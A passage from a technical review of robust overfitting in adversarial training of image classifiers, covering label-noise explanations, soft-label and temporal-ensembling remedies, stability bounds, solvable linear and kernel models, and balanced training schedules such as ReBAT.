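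To vary data quality, they trained ten networks adversarially and scored each training image by the average probability that the networks gave to the correct label for the unattacked image. Robust overfitting faded when they trained only on high-scoring images. A high score may mean that an image is unambiguous, as the theory requires, or only that it is easy for this kind of network. For example, an unusual photo of a cat can be hard for a network even if everyone would call it a cat.

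### What happened after 1,000 epochs

In ordinary training with wrong labels, large networks' test error rises but eventually falls again. If implicit label noise has the same effect, test error in adversarial training should eventually fall too. Chengyu Dong and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different widths with PGD on the full CIFAR-10 training set for far longer than usual. They used stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay.

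- In a large network, with a width factor of 5, robust test error fell, rose, and fell again after about 1,000 epochs.
- In a medium-sized network, it fell and then rose, without a second fall.
- In a small network, it fell throughout.

These are the three patterns Nakkiran and colleagues found in ordinary training with 20% wrong labels. Rice and colleagues had concluded that robust overfitting and double descent were separate, but their main runs lasted only 200 epochs. The longer runs suggest that robust overfitting can be the middle part of a double descent.

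The second fall also appeared with a cosine learning-rate schedule and with one that rose to 0.2 and then decreased to zero, both over 1,000 epochs. It didn't appear when the rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 500. Chengyu Dong and colleagues suspect that the very low rate late in that run only delayed the second fall. It also came later in VGG-11, an older type of network that performed worse.

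Training longer isn't always wrong for adversarial training, but stopping at the first minimum of robust error is still the safer choice. A second fall helps only if robust error ends up below that minimum, and Chengyu Dong and colleagues don't claim that it did. With ten attack steps per update, 1,000 epochs of adversarial training also take about as much computation as 11,000 ordinary epochs. Someone who cuts the learning rate in steps, as most recipes do, may see no recovery in that time.

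### Softening the labels

A more practical response is to correct the labels. Chengyu Dong and colleagues do this with a form of distillation. They first train a network adversarially in the usual way, then train a second network of the same design, using the first network's predictions on the attacked images as part of the second's labels.

Two settings control how soft the labels are. The temperature T divides the first network's scores before they become probabilities, so values above 1 make the probabilities more even. The mixing weight λ sets the weight of these probabilities relative to the original label. Suppose that, after the temperature adjustment, the first network gives an attacked cat photo a 60% chance of being a cat, 30% a dog and 10% something else. With a λ of 0.8, the new label is 68% cat (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%), 24% dog and 8% something else.

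The team chose the two settings, T and λ, that best predicted the labels of attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10, these were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. They compared the results with those from ordinary labels and from fixed settings used in earlier work (T = 2 and λ = 0.5). The figures are AutoAttack accuracy at the best and final checkpoints of a PreActResNet-18.

| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Softened, fixed settings | Softened, tuned settings |
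|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 48.76% → 46.33% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 25.77% → 23.58% | 26.36% → 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% → 15.40% | 17.86% → 17.18% | 18.29% → 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, the drop shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25, and the best checkpoint improved by 1.7 points. The final network's clean accuracy was 84.5%, slightly below the 84.9% with ordinary labels. Under a random-search attack, which doesn't use gradients, the drop shrank from 4.57 points to 0.06, so the improvement doesn't come from the network's gradients becoming less useful to PGD.

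The softened labels kept robust accuracy at about the same level when training continued to 400 epochs, so the extra epochs no longer did harm but weren't very useful. The method also needs an extra network, and one pair of settings for the entire dataset can't correct each image's label accurately.

Softer labels help, which fits the label-noise explanation but doesn't prove it. They also reduce the pressure to fit a difficult image by any available means, even when the original label is correct. Lee and Chung's distillation experiments support this, since student networks kept their robustness when the teacher network was unsure about the hard images.

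### Can a network memorise labels under attack?

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Yinpeng Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar explanation by studying memorisation. The team gave the CIFAR-10 training images completely random labels and trained a Wide ResNet on them adversarially. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images with TRADES, both with and without an attack, but it failed to learn the labels at all with plain PGD training. Changing the network, optimiser, perturbation radius or number of attack steps didn't help.

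TRADES memorised the random labels and plain PGD training did not because of how training starts. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, so the network memorised those first, over about 25 epochs, and only then became robust on them. Plain PGD training has no clean loss, and its gradients are unstable because a small change in the weights can make the attack choose a quite different perturbation. If moving an image by ε changes the gradient by at most Kε, this switch can add up to 2εK to the change in the adversarial gradient, however small the change in the weights. When PGD training began with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial one, it memorised the random labels too, so the network had enough capacity to do so.

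Yinpeng Dong and colleagues then propose that robust overfitting comes from memorising one-hot labels, which assign 100% probability to one class and none to the others. Some images naturally lie close to the boundary between classes, so a network shouldn't be certain about the worst version of them that an attacker can produce. Training with one-hot labels pushes the network towards certainty even on these images, and after the learning-rate cut it becomes certain about them.

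One piece of evidence for misleading labels is that overfitting disappears when the attack radius is small. Another is that the same images are hard for different networks. Two networks trained from different random starts gave similar rankings of all the training images by loss under attack. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85, meaning that the networks agreed on which image was harder for about 92% of image pairs. This shows that difficulty is mostly a property of the images, but not that the hard ones have misleading labels.

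Their remedy, temporal ensembling, doesn't need an extra network. For each training image, it keeps a running average of the network's own predictions from earlier epochs and penalises predictions under attack that differ greatly from this average. A network that has been unsure about an image for 90 epochs is therefore penalised if it suddenly becomes certain. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method reduced the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.90 points to 0.97 and raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 41.8% to 49.6%, but final clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 82.8%.

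The team also tried label smoothing, which takes the same small amount of probability from every label and spreads it over the other classes, but accuracy still dropped by 4.63 points. Softening all labels equally is not enough, and the useful methods soften them most where the network has trouble. This would be expected if the mismatch varies from image to image.

### Are the easy images or the hard ones to blame?

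In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) attribute the harm from longer adversarial training to images on which the network already has a small loss. Their experiment seems to contradict the misleading-label explanation, under which the images the network finds hardest should do the most harm.

One group of researchers trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and left out images whose loss under attack fell within certain ranges. Leaving out large-loss images from about epoch 100 onward, just before overfitting normally begins, did little to reduce overfitting. Leaving out small-loss images from the start of training eliminated it. They conclude that some attacked images become too easy for the attack strength and that training on them does harm.

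Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) blame hard images instead, in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000. Robust test accuracy declined with the random images but not with the easiest. Training on the hardest images overfitted even more and failed to produce a robust network. In ordinary training, for which the images were ranked separately, the hardest 10,000 caused no severe overfitting, and the network still learned something useful from them.

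They also trained on the full dataset and followed ten groups of images, sorted by difficulty. The network fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss on the hard groups fell fastest, and robust test error rose at the same time.

These findings look contradictory because each team sorts the images differently. Yu and colleagues use the loss at the current point in training, so an image can move from one category to the other. Liu and colleagues give each image a single difficulty score for the whole run. They average the image's loss under attack over all epochs, then calculate the share of training images with a higher average, counting ties as half. A score of 0 means hardest and 1 means easiest.

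Some invented losses show how one image can be both hard and small-loss, if training lasts 200 epochs and the learning rate drops halfway.

| Image | Loss before the cut | Loss after the cut | Average loss | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy throughout | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Easy | Small-loss |
| Fitted late | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Hard | Small-loss |
| Never fitted | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | Hard | Large-loss |

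An image like the one in the middle row could cause overfitting under either account. Yu and colleagues have evidence that such images contribute most to it. They separated images whose loss was already small before the learning-rate cut from those whose loss became small afterwards, and traced the overfitting mainly to the second group.

The threshold for a "small" loss is also high, so the network still gets many "small-loss" images wrong. In the training method that Yu and colleagues built on this finding, the threshold on CIFAR-10 is a loss of 1.5, which means giving the correct class a probability of 22%. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%, when guessing evenly would give 1%.

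This also affects how to interpret the removal experiment. If training ignores every image whose loss falls below a threshold, the network cannot fit any image closely, including the hard ones. The result shows that close fitting is harmful, but it doesn't show that easy images cause the harm.

Both findings can hold, but they don't fit together perfectly. If only the hardest images mattered, leaving out the large-loss images at epoch 100 should have prevented much of the decline, because the hardest images still have a large loss at that point. The decline continued, so moderately hard images must do harm too. A random selection of 10,000 images also led to overfitting, even though most of them were not among the hardest.

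### Remedies for each diagnosis

Yu and colleagues try to keep the loss on each image from falling below a threshold. One version of their method scales any smaller loss up to that threshold. It held accuracy under PGD almost constant at 56.9%, but this figure was misleading, because accuracy under AutoAttack never rose above 28.1%, far below the 48.0% that plain adversarial training reached.

The other version works better. Before each update, it shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on small-loss images, then computes the gradient at the shifted weights. AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 50.7% to 50.3%, compared with 48.0% to 42.1% in plain adversarial training, and both methods had the same final clean accuracy.

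Researchers developed temporal ensembling out of concern about large-loss images, and weight shifting out of concern about small-loss ones. If the two kinds of image caused overfitting separately, combining the methods should help more than using either alone. Hameed and Buesser (2022) tested this in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Final AutoAttack accuracy was 42.6% with plain training, 49.0% with temporal ensembling, 50.0% with weight shifting and 50.5% with both. The combination added little, probably because both methods stop the network from becoming confident about images it used to find hard. By the end of training, more than 40% of the training images had a loss below 0.5 with plain training, compared with about 20% with weight shifting.

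Unlike weight shifting, temporal ensembling apparently has to soften the targets before the network memorises the original labels. On SVHN, Hameed and Buesser found that it did nothing to prevent overfitting, because the network had already fitted the training images by the time the penalty took effect. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues had reported a drop of less than one point on the same dataset with a different learning-rate schedule.

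Liu and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in other successful methods. One gives hard images a smaller attack radius, and another replaces their labels with targets that are easier to fit. They also gave hard images less weight in a fast form of adversarial training, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5% to 46.2%. Adding soft targets based on running averages raised it further, to 51.2%. A method that gave hard images more weight had looked promising until stronger attacks defeated it.

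Hard images can still help, though. When Liu and colleagues added more images to the training set, starting with the easiest, robustness kept improving as long as they stopped training early. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Lee, Lee and colleagues concluded that adversarial training fits hard images only by memorising their labels. Removing such images can make a network more robust, but choosing a cutoff is difficult. Lee, Lee and colleagues instead keep the images and soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

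### What label noise leaves unexplained

Label noise depends on how much the attack changes an image, so it should decrease as the perturbations get smaller. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) found that perturbations got smaller during adversarial training while the attacked images became harder to learn from.

Researchers saved a network at many points during PGD training and used each saved version to attack the training and test images. For each version, they then used ordinary training to fit a new network to the attacked training images, and tested it on the attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, the new network's error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.9% at the 120th, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 49%. The rise coincided with robust overfitting. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where robust overfitting didn't occur, the error stayed low throughout.

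The low starting figure is a problem for the label-noise account. At the 80th checkpoint, a new network could recover the original labels of more than 96% of the attacked test images, so the attack hadn't made those labels unpredictable.

The later rise in error must come from something other than larger perturbations. Tian and Mao started the attack from many random points around the same image and measured how far apart the results were. This spread grew during training, as did the angle between the results, even though the attacked images moved closer to the clean ones. They suggest that the boundary between classes becomes more contorted as the network memorises training images, so the best direction of attack changes over short distances. They also prove that a small spread guarantees a small gap between training and test error on attacked images, but this result only sets an upper limit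 on the gap, so it can't show that a large spread causes a large gap.

Part of the rise may come from the design of the experiment. Tian and Mao treat the attacked training and test images as samples from the same distribution, but the network that produced the attacks had been trained only on the training images. Once it has memorised those images, its attacks on them may look different from its attacks on new images. This difference alone would make a new network do badly on the test set. In either case, the harder data could be a result of memorisation rather than its cause.

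The theory also doesn't explain why clean accuracy usually keeps rising. In ordinary training, wrong labels increase the error on clean test images. Even if only attacked images have misleading labels, fitting them can affect clean images too, because the network uses the same weights for both. The theory still has to explain why fitting bad labels moves the decision boundary closer to clean images without putting many of them on the wrong side.

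Label noise alone also cannot explain why the decline depends so much on how the network learns. The Muon optimiser nearly eliminated the decline with the original labels and the usual kind of attack. Wang and colleagues saw no decline in 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 with weight decay. Misleading labels may be present in all these runs, but they do little harm until the network starts to fit them.

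*On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) treats the clean images and the perturbations as separate factors and traces the decline to the clean images. This evidence fits better with the explanation that some images are hard than with the explanation that labels become wrong only because of the attack.

Lee and Chung's shuffling experiment is even harder to explain by slightly wrong labels. When Lee and Chung replaced the labels of hard images with random ones, robust test accuracy rose and fell just as before. If small errors in those labels were enough to cause the decline, random labels should have made it much worse. Either the original labels were already about as uninformative as random ones, which would take far more than a 10% shift, or the harm comes from forcing the network to fit images that it can't recognise by robust features, whatever their labels.

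## What do stability bounds and solvable models predict?

Experiments can link robust overfitting to hard images, but image classifiers are too complicated for theorists to derive what training must do to them, so they simplify the problem in two ways. Some keep the training procedure general and prove a limit on how much any single example can affect the result. Others choose models simple enough to solve, such as linear classifiers, and calculate the robust error directly.

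### Swapping one training example

Suppose two runs start from the same weights and draw examples in the same random order, but one of the n training examples is different. If the two finished networks have nearly the same loss on every possible input, the training procedure is stable. Formally, a procedure A is uniformly stable with constant s if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and for every input z,

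E[ h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z) ] ≤ s,

where h is the loss and the average is over the procedure's random choices.

Stability limits overfitting because, before training, a training example and a new example are interchangeable. The expected loss on a training example therefore equals the expected loss on a new example if it had been swapped into the training set before training. So the gap between test loss and training loss is the average effect of one swap, which can't exceed s.

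Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used this idea to bound the gap for stochastic gradient descent. The simplest case is a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped as a function of the weights. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss by at most L × r and its gradient by at most β × r, and that the step size α is no more than 1/β. The distance between the weights of the two runs starts at zero and can change in two ways:

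- Usually both runs draw the same example. A convex loss gets steeper as one moves away from its minimum, so the two steps bring the runs closer together or leave their distance unchanged. The limit on α prevents overshooting.
- With probability 1/n, they draw the example that differs. Each gradient has a length of at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2αL.

On average, then, the distance grows by at most 2αL/n per step. Adding this up over T steps and multiplying by L to turn distance into loss gives

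gap ≤ 2L²αT/n.

If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces αT, as in the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018). Doubling the number of steps doubles the bound, and doubling the dataset halves it. But an epoch on a larger dataset takes more steps, so for a fixed number of epochs the bound doesn't improve with more data.

Hardt and colleagues concluded that shorter training has benefits beyond saving time. But their bound allows the generalization gap to grow without requiring it to, so it's compatible with the margin argument, in which an ordinary classifier keeps improving for a very long time.

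### What the attack adds

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, by Xiao, Fan and colleagues, repeats this derivation for adversarial training. The part about shared examples no longer works, because of the same instability that kept plain PGD training from memorising random labels: a tiny change in the weights can switch the attack to a different perturbation. If the gradient changes by at most L_z for each unit of change in the image, this switch makes it jump by at most

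η = 2 × L_z × ε.

A single weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose the adversarial loss on some example is ε|w|, with ε = 0.03. Its slope is 0.03 when w is positive and −0.03 when w is negative. Two runs, at w = 0.0001 and w = −0.0001, each take a gradient step with step size α = 0.1. Each weight moves by 0.003 and crosses zero, ending at −0.0029 and 0.0029 respectively. The distance between them grows from 0.0002 to 0.0058, even though both runs used the same example.

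A shared example can therefore add up to αη to the distance, and nearly every step uses a shared example. The bound becomes

gap ≤ L × (η + 2L/n) × (sum of the step sizes).

The term with 2L/n is the old bound, which we can call the swap term. The term with η, the attack term, grows with ε and with the length of training but doesn't depend on n.

For scale, this example arbitrarily sets both L and L_z to 1 and uses the usual 200-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. The step sizes add up to about 4,125.

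| Number of examples (same number of steps) | Swap term | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.17 | 259 |
| 50 million | 0.00017 | 259 |

Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, and the bound's attack term exceeds that before the first epoch ends. The bound is therefore worthless as a numerical guarantee and is useful only if its form matches what happens in practice.

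The form does produce an early peak. Xiao, Fan and colleagues add a standard limit on how far training is from the lowest possible training loss. With a constant step size, and with D as the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, the total excess loss is at most

LηαT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α.

The first two parts grow with T and the third shrinks, so there is a best time to stop:

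T* = D / ( α × √(Lη + 2L²/n) ).

With the same constants, α = 0.1 and D = 10, the best stopping time is about 400 steps for adversarial training and 15,800 for ordinary training. The ratio of 40 doesn't depend on α or D. So the theory correctly predicts that adversarial training should stop much sooner. But it also gives ordinary training a finite best stopping time, after which the bound rises without limit.

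### Does the bound match real training runs?

The best match is with attack strength, since robust test accuracy does fall faster at larger radii, but most other explanations predict this too.

The match with the learning rate is poor. In the usual schedule, the first 100 epochs account for 95% of the summed step sizes, and everything after the first cut accounts for only 5%. The bound therefore allows nearly all the drift to happen while robust test accuracy is still rising, and very little during the decline.

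Part of the mismatch arises because the bound limits only the generalisation gap, which can widen while test loss is still improving. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, measured the gap and robust test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The gap grew throughout training, but robust test accuracy rose for 100 epochs and began to fall only at the first learning-rate cut. The gap can also narrow while robust test accuracy falls, as happened when they poisoned the CIFAR-100 data more strongly.

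The bounds may also miss changes in a network's sensitivity during training, because L_z is a worst case over all possible weights. Tian and Mao found that attacks from different starting points ended up further apart as robust overfitting set in, which suggests that the gradient jumps become larger late in the run. A bound that tracked the sensitivity at the current weights might fit the decline better. Xiao, Fan and colleagues suggest controlling this local sensitivity with a penalty, but leave it for future work.

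It's also unclear how fast the attack term really grows. They prove that, for some convex losses, the distance between the two runs grows at least in proportion to

ηα√T + LαT/n.

This shows that the attack term doesn't come only from a loose proof. But √T is much smaller than T, and the result is for a specially chosen loss, not a neural network's. The upper bound assumes that every jump pushes the runs further apart, but in the one-weight example, the next step returns both runs to where they started.

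In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng derived an upper bound that grows with √T but doesn't involve ε. Xiao, Fan and colleagues object that it stays the same as ε approaches zero, when adversarial training becomes ordinary training. That's a fair objection, but the older bound is tighter in long runs, after about 250 steps with the constants above and ignoring constant factors. The measured curves don't settle which growth rate is right. At a radius of 2/255, robust accuracy fell roughly in proportion to T, and at larger radii the fall looked more like √T, which the authors can't explain.

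Neural network losses aren't convex, so even a step on a shared, unattacked example can multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + αβ. With a constant step size, this bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. The non-convex proofs avoid that by requiring the step size to shrink in proportion to 1/t. On that schedule, the step size would be a thousandth of its initial value by the third epoch on CIFAR-10, while real runs keep it at 0.1 for 39,100 steps.

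Later work has refined the bound without removing the attack term. Wang, Liu and Gao replace the worst possible dataset with an average one, so their bound depends on how much gradients vary between examples and how good the starting weights are. For convex losses, this improves only the terms that already shrink with n. Their main theorems also cover at most one pass through the data, while robust overfitting usually appears after about a hundred passes. Their version for several passes includes the trained network's expected adversarial loss on new data, which is what one would like to predict. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025), Hosseini, Cao and Sayed extend the convex analysis to decentralised training. They again find that the bound grows with both attack strength and the number of steps, and their experiments with logistic regression agree.

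### An algorithm without the attack term

If jumps in the gradient cause robust overfitting, an algorithm that smooths them out should prevent it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, designed one. It keeps two sets of weights, the working weights w and an anchor u. With the anchor fixed, it trains w to minimise

(average adversarial loss at w) + (p/2) × (distance between w and u)².

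The added penalty acts like a spring that pulls w towards the anchor. The algorithm then moves the anchor part of the way towards w,

u ← τu + (1 − τ)w,

and repeats both steps. The best solutions are the same as for normal adversarial training, because the penalty is zero when w and u are equal.

The expression's lowest value, as a function of the anchor u, is called the Moreau envelope. In the convex case, it is smooth even where the adversarial loss has a kink. In the one-weight example with p = 1, the w that minimizes the expression is exactly zero for any anchor between −0.03 and 0.03. Anchors at 0.0001 and −0.0001 therefore move closer together, towards zero, whereas ordinary gradient steps moved the two runs apart.

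Because of the spring, swapping one training example also moves the best w by at most 2L/(np). In each round, the anchor moves a fraction αp of the way to w, so the round adds at most 2Lα/n to the distance between the anchors trained with and without the swap. After T rounds, the bound has the same form as Hardt and colleagues' bound and contains no attack term.

But T now counts moves of the anchor, and each round contains many weight updates. The guarantee also requires nearly solving the inner problem in each round. In the convex analysis, the total number of updates grows like n², or roughly 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10, compared with about 78,000 in a normal 200-epoch run. For non-convex losses, the ordinary loss must be smooth and the spring must be stiff enough to outweigh any downward curvature. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't fully fit these assumptions.

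They first tried the algorithm on a simple problem with a kinked loss and no attack. As they increased the number of examples from 10 to 100,000, the gap between training and test loss approached zero with the new algorithm but not with stochastic gradient descent. When they used the new algorithm for adversarial training on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy no longer declined after the first learning-rate cut.

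The improvement in final accuracy was smaller. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% with plain adversarial training and from 51.9% to 55.2% with TRADES. The baselines come from earlier work by Gowal and colleagues. They are close to the accuracy of the best checkpoints of similar networks, which may be why the gains are well below the usual drop of five or six points.

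Xiao, Zhang and colleagues treat robust overfitting and the shortage of data as separate problems whose effects add up, each matching one term of the bound. Consistent with this, their algorithm gave almost the same gain with extra training images as without them. But the extra images helped more than the algorithm did, adding about 7.5 points. This fits the theory poorly, because the attack term, which more data can't reduce, should be by far the larger one in long runs unless L_z is tiny.

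It's also doubtful that the smoothing is what helps, because most of the benefit seems to come from weight averaging. The algorithm reduces to weight averaging as the spring becomes infinitely weak, and its own paper reports that averaging achieves similar robust accuracy in practice, although averaging lacks the same guarantee. For convex losses, Xiao, Fan and colleagues had proved only that averaging over the whole run halves the bound, because a distance that grows steadily is, on average, half its final size. The opposite variant keeps the spring but removes the averaging by moving the anchor all the way to w each time. It's provably stable in the convex case, yet it performed about as well as stochastic gradient descent and didn't prevent robust overfitting.

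Averaging doesn't always work. An averaged network in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* still lost six points. The type of average may matter. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues weighted all rounds equally, so by the 200th round the newest weights make up only 1/200 of the anchor and late changes hardly affect it.

### Overfitting without noise

Stability bounds apply to a class of losses, so they can't show what will happen to a particular model. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) instead analyses linear models with correct labels. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly.

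In the first model, each input x is a list of d random numbers and its label is exactly θ*·x, for some true weight vector θ* of length 1. There are fewer examples than dimensions, so many weight vectors fit the data. Gradient descent converges to the shortest of them. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights, so it doesn't fit the data exactly. At test time, an attacker can move x by a distance ε, but only in directions that don't change the true answer.

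The fitted weights can be wrong in two ways. They can have the wrong size along θ*, by an amount a, and they can put weight of total length b on irrelevant directions. The clean squared error is a² + b². The attacker can exploit only the irrelevant weight, and the robust error is

a² + (1 + ε²)b² + ε × √(8/π) × b × √(a² + b²).

For a model with twice as many dimensions as examples and an ε of 0.4, their theorem gives the following values.

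| | Exact fit | Ridge penalty, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error along the true direction, a² | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Weight on irrelevant directions, b² | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Clean error | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Robust error | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The penalty makes the clean predictions slightly worse, but the robust error improves because irrelevant weight increases error more under attack. An exact fit minimizes clean error but not robust error, even though there is no noise to overfit. But this model uses ordinary training and applies the attack only afterwards.

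The second model does use adversarial training. It trains a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, and the true rule depends on only one coordinate. In simulations with 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, robust error and clean error both rose when the ridge penalty was weakened well beyond the point where the classifier withstood every attack on the training data.

Donhauser and colleagues suggest that pursuing a large margin is the cause. In so many dimensions, the training examples are almost perpendicular to each other, so keeping the boundary far from all of them requires spreading weight over many coordinates. An ℓ∞ attack can change all those coordinates at once. The classifier with the largest margin on attacked training data is therefore less robust on new data than one that has a good average margin and uses fewer coordinates.

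Their proofs concern ridge penalties, in the limit where the numbers of dimensions and examples both grow large. Earlier work connects ridge penalties with early stopping for linear regression, so the result is also relevant to training time there. For adversarially trained classifiers, they simulated early stopping and left a formal proof for future work. In the simulations, the margin on attacked training data grew as gradient descent continued, but stopping earlier gave lower clean and robust error.

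These simulations also tested whether robust overfitting requires implicit label noise. An attack with a radius of 0.1 pushed about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which made their labels wrong. With only attacks that never change the correct label, the robust error was about the same and overfitting still occurred. So, at least in this model, misleading labels aren't necessary for robust overfitting.

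In *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, Zhang and Li (2023) found a different kind of harm in curved models. Kernel regression makes predictions from a new input's similarity to the training inputs, and it approximates the behaviour of very wide neural networks. If an attacker can move each training input slightly, the safest curve is flat at every training point. But the curve still has to get from one label to the next, so it must be steeper between those points.

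In their simplest case, the true function is a straight line from −1 to 1 between two nearby points, at t = −1 and t = 1. With almost no penalty, adversarial training gives approximately

f(t) = 1.5t − 0.5t³.

This curve passes through both points and is flat at each, but its slope in the middle is 1.5, compared with 1 for the straight line. It resists small attacks on the training points but is more vulnerable between them. A suitable penalty, about ε² in size, produces a better curve than either extreme.

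Zhang and Li also tracked unpenalised adversarial training on simulated data with 50 training examples. The clean test error fell from 0.238 after 10 iterations to 0.136 after 1,000, then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The steepest slope on the test data, their measure of vulnerability, increased by 24% between 1,000 and 30,000 iterations. On handwritten digits, a related method that trains on random noise beat ordinary regression even with almost no penalty. Their theory doesn't predict this, and they suspect numerical problems.

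In both papers' adversarial simulations, clean error rises as robustness falls. In image classifiers, clean accuracy usually keeps rising during robust overfitting, so the simulated models reproduce the loss of robustness but not the gain in clean accuracy.

### When an exact fit does no harm

Adversarial training can also fit wrong labels perfectly and still produce a robust network. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves this for two-layer networks. The data form two clusters, centred at μ and −μ, and a small share β of the labels is wrong. After enough steps of adversarial training, the network withstands every attack on the training set, including the examples with wrong labels. Its robust error on new data is at most β plus a term that is very small when the clusters are far enough apart. Since a share β of the test labels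 is also wrong, no classifier could do much better. The guarantee holds however much longer training continues.

A gap between training and test error is unavoidable here, because the network fits random labels that it can't predict on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a similar result for regression. Let σ² be the unavoidable noise in the labels, R the clean training error, ρ the attack radius and K the steepest slope the function can have. Then

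robust gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Kρ)².

For example, suppose σ² is 0.04 and Kρ is 0.05. The gap must be at least 0.0175 when the training error R is 0.01, and at least 0.0375 when R is zero. Longer training usually lowers R, which raises this minimum. But the gap can widen purely because training error falls, with no change in error on new data. The minimum gap is also largest when ρ is zero, so the inequality doesn't explain why adversarial training suffers more than ordinary training.

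The two results on classification differ in several of their conditions.

| | Donhauser and colleagues | Wang, Zhang and Arora |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One cloud, cut in half by the true boundary | Two well-separated clusters |
| Wrong labels | None | A small share |
| Dimensions | 8 per example in the main simulation | More than the square of the number of examples |
| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2, small relative to the size of μ |
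| Result of an exact fit | Higher robust error than with a penalty | Nearly the lowest possible robust error |

The separation between classes probably matters more than label noise, which clearly doesn't decide the outcome, since the harm occurs in the model without it. In a single cloud, many examples lie close to the true boundary, and the classifier can give them a large margin only by using irrelevant coordinates. With two distant clusters, the direction between the centres already gives most examples a large margin, so the network needs only small adjustments to fit the wrong labels. In so many dimensions, these adjustments hardly affect predictions on new inputs.

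CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the conditions of the benign result. Its images have 3,072 dimensions, which under the theorem is enough for at most about 55 examples, while 50,000 examples would require more than 2.5 billion dimensions. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, because in simulations with 100 examples and only about 1,000 dimensions, robust test error still settled near the 10% noise level. The error rose under stronger attacks, and the researchers say that moderately strong attacks remain an open problem.

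The proof also depends on all training examples having a similar influence on the weights. The network classifies every training example correctly after the first adversarial step, and from then on the examples' influences stay within a constant factor of one another. The theorem does not cover the late stage of real adversarial training, when the network fits the hard images and robust test error rises.

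## Can balanced training schedules stop the overfitting?

Balanced training schedules can stop the overfitting on CIFAR-10, at least for 200 epochs. Wang and colleagues designed two training methods, ReBAT and ReBAT++ (from "rebalanced adversarial training"), that produce models whose robust accuracy is about as high at the end of training as at the best checkpoint. There is much less evidence that extra epochs then become useful.

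Both methods follow from the idea that a learning-rate cut makes the trainer too strong for the attacker. Both restrain the trainer, and ReBAT++ also strengthens the attacker.

### The three adjustments

The first adjustment builds on weight averaging. Alongside the current weights θ, training keeps a running average φ and updates it by

φ ← γφ + (1 − γ)θ, with γ = 0.999.

If this happens after every batch, φ covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10. Averaging cancels much of the random movement between batches, so the averaged network is usually more robust than the current one. But unlike the equally weighted average of Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, it lags only a few epochs behind the current network, so it overfits soon after that network does.

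Wang and colleagues therefore also pull the current network towards the average. For an attacked image x with label y, they minimise

cross-entropy( f_θ(x), y ) + λ × KL( f_θ(x) ‖ f_φ(x) ),

where f_θ(x) and f_φ(x) are the class probabilities from the current and the averaged network. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the pull.

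For example, suppose the averaged network gives an attacked photo of a cat a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. With cross-entropy alone, the current network can keep lowering its loss by raising its cat probability up to 100%. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.51 if the current network also answers 60%, falls to a minimum of 0.31 at about 83%, and rises to 0.47 at 99%. As the averaged network's cat probability catches up, the minimum moves higher, so the penalty slows the memorisation of a difficult image but doesn't prevent it.

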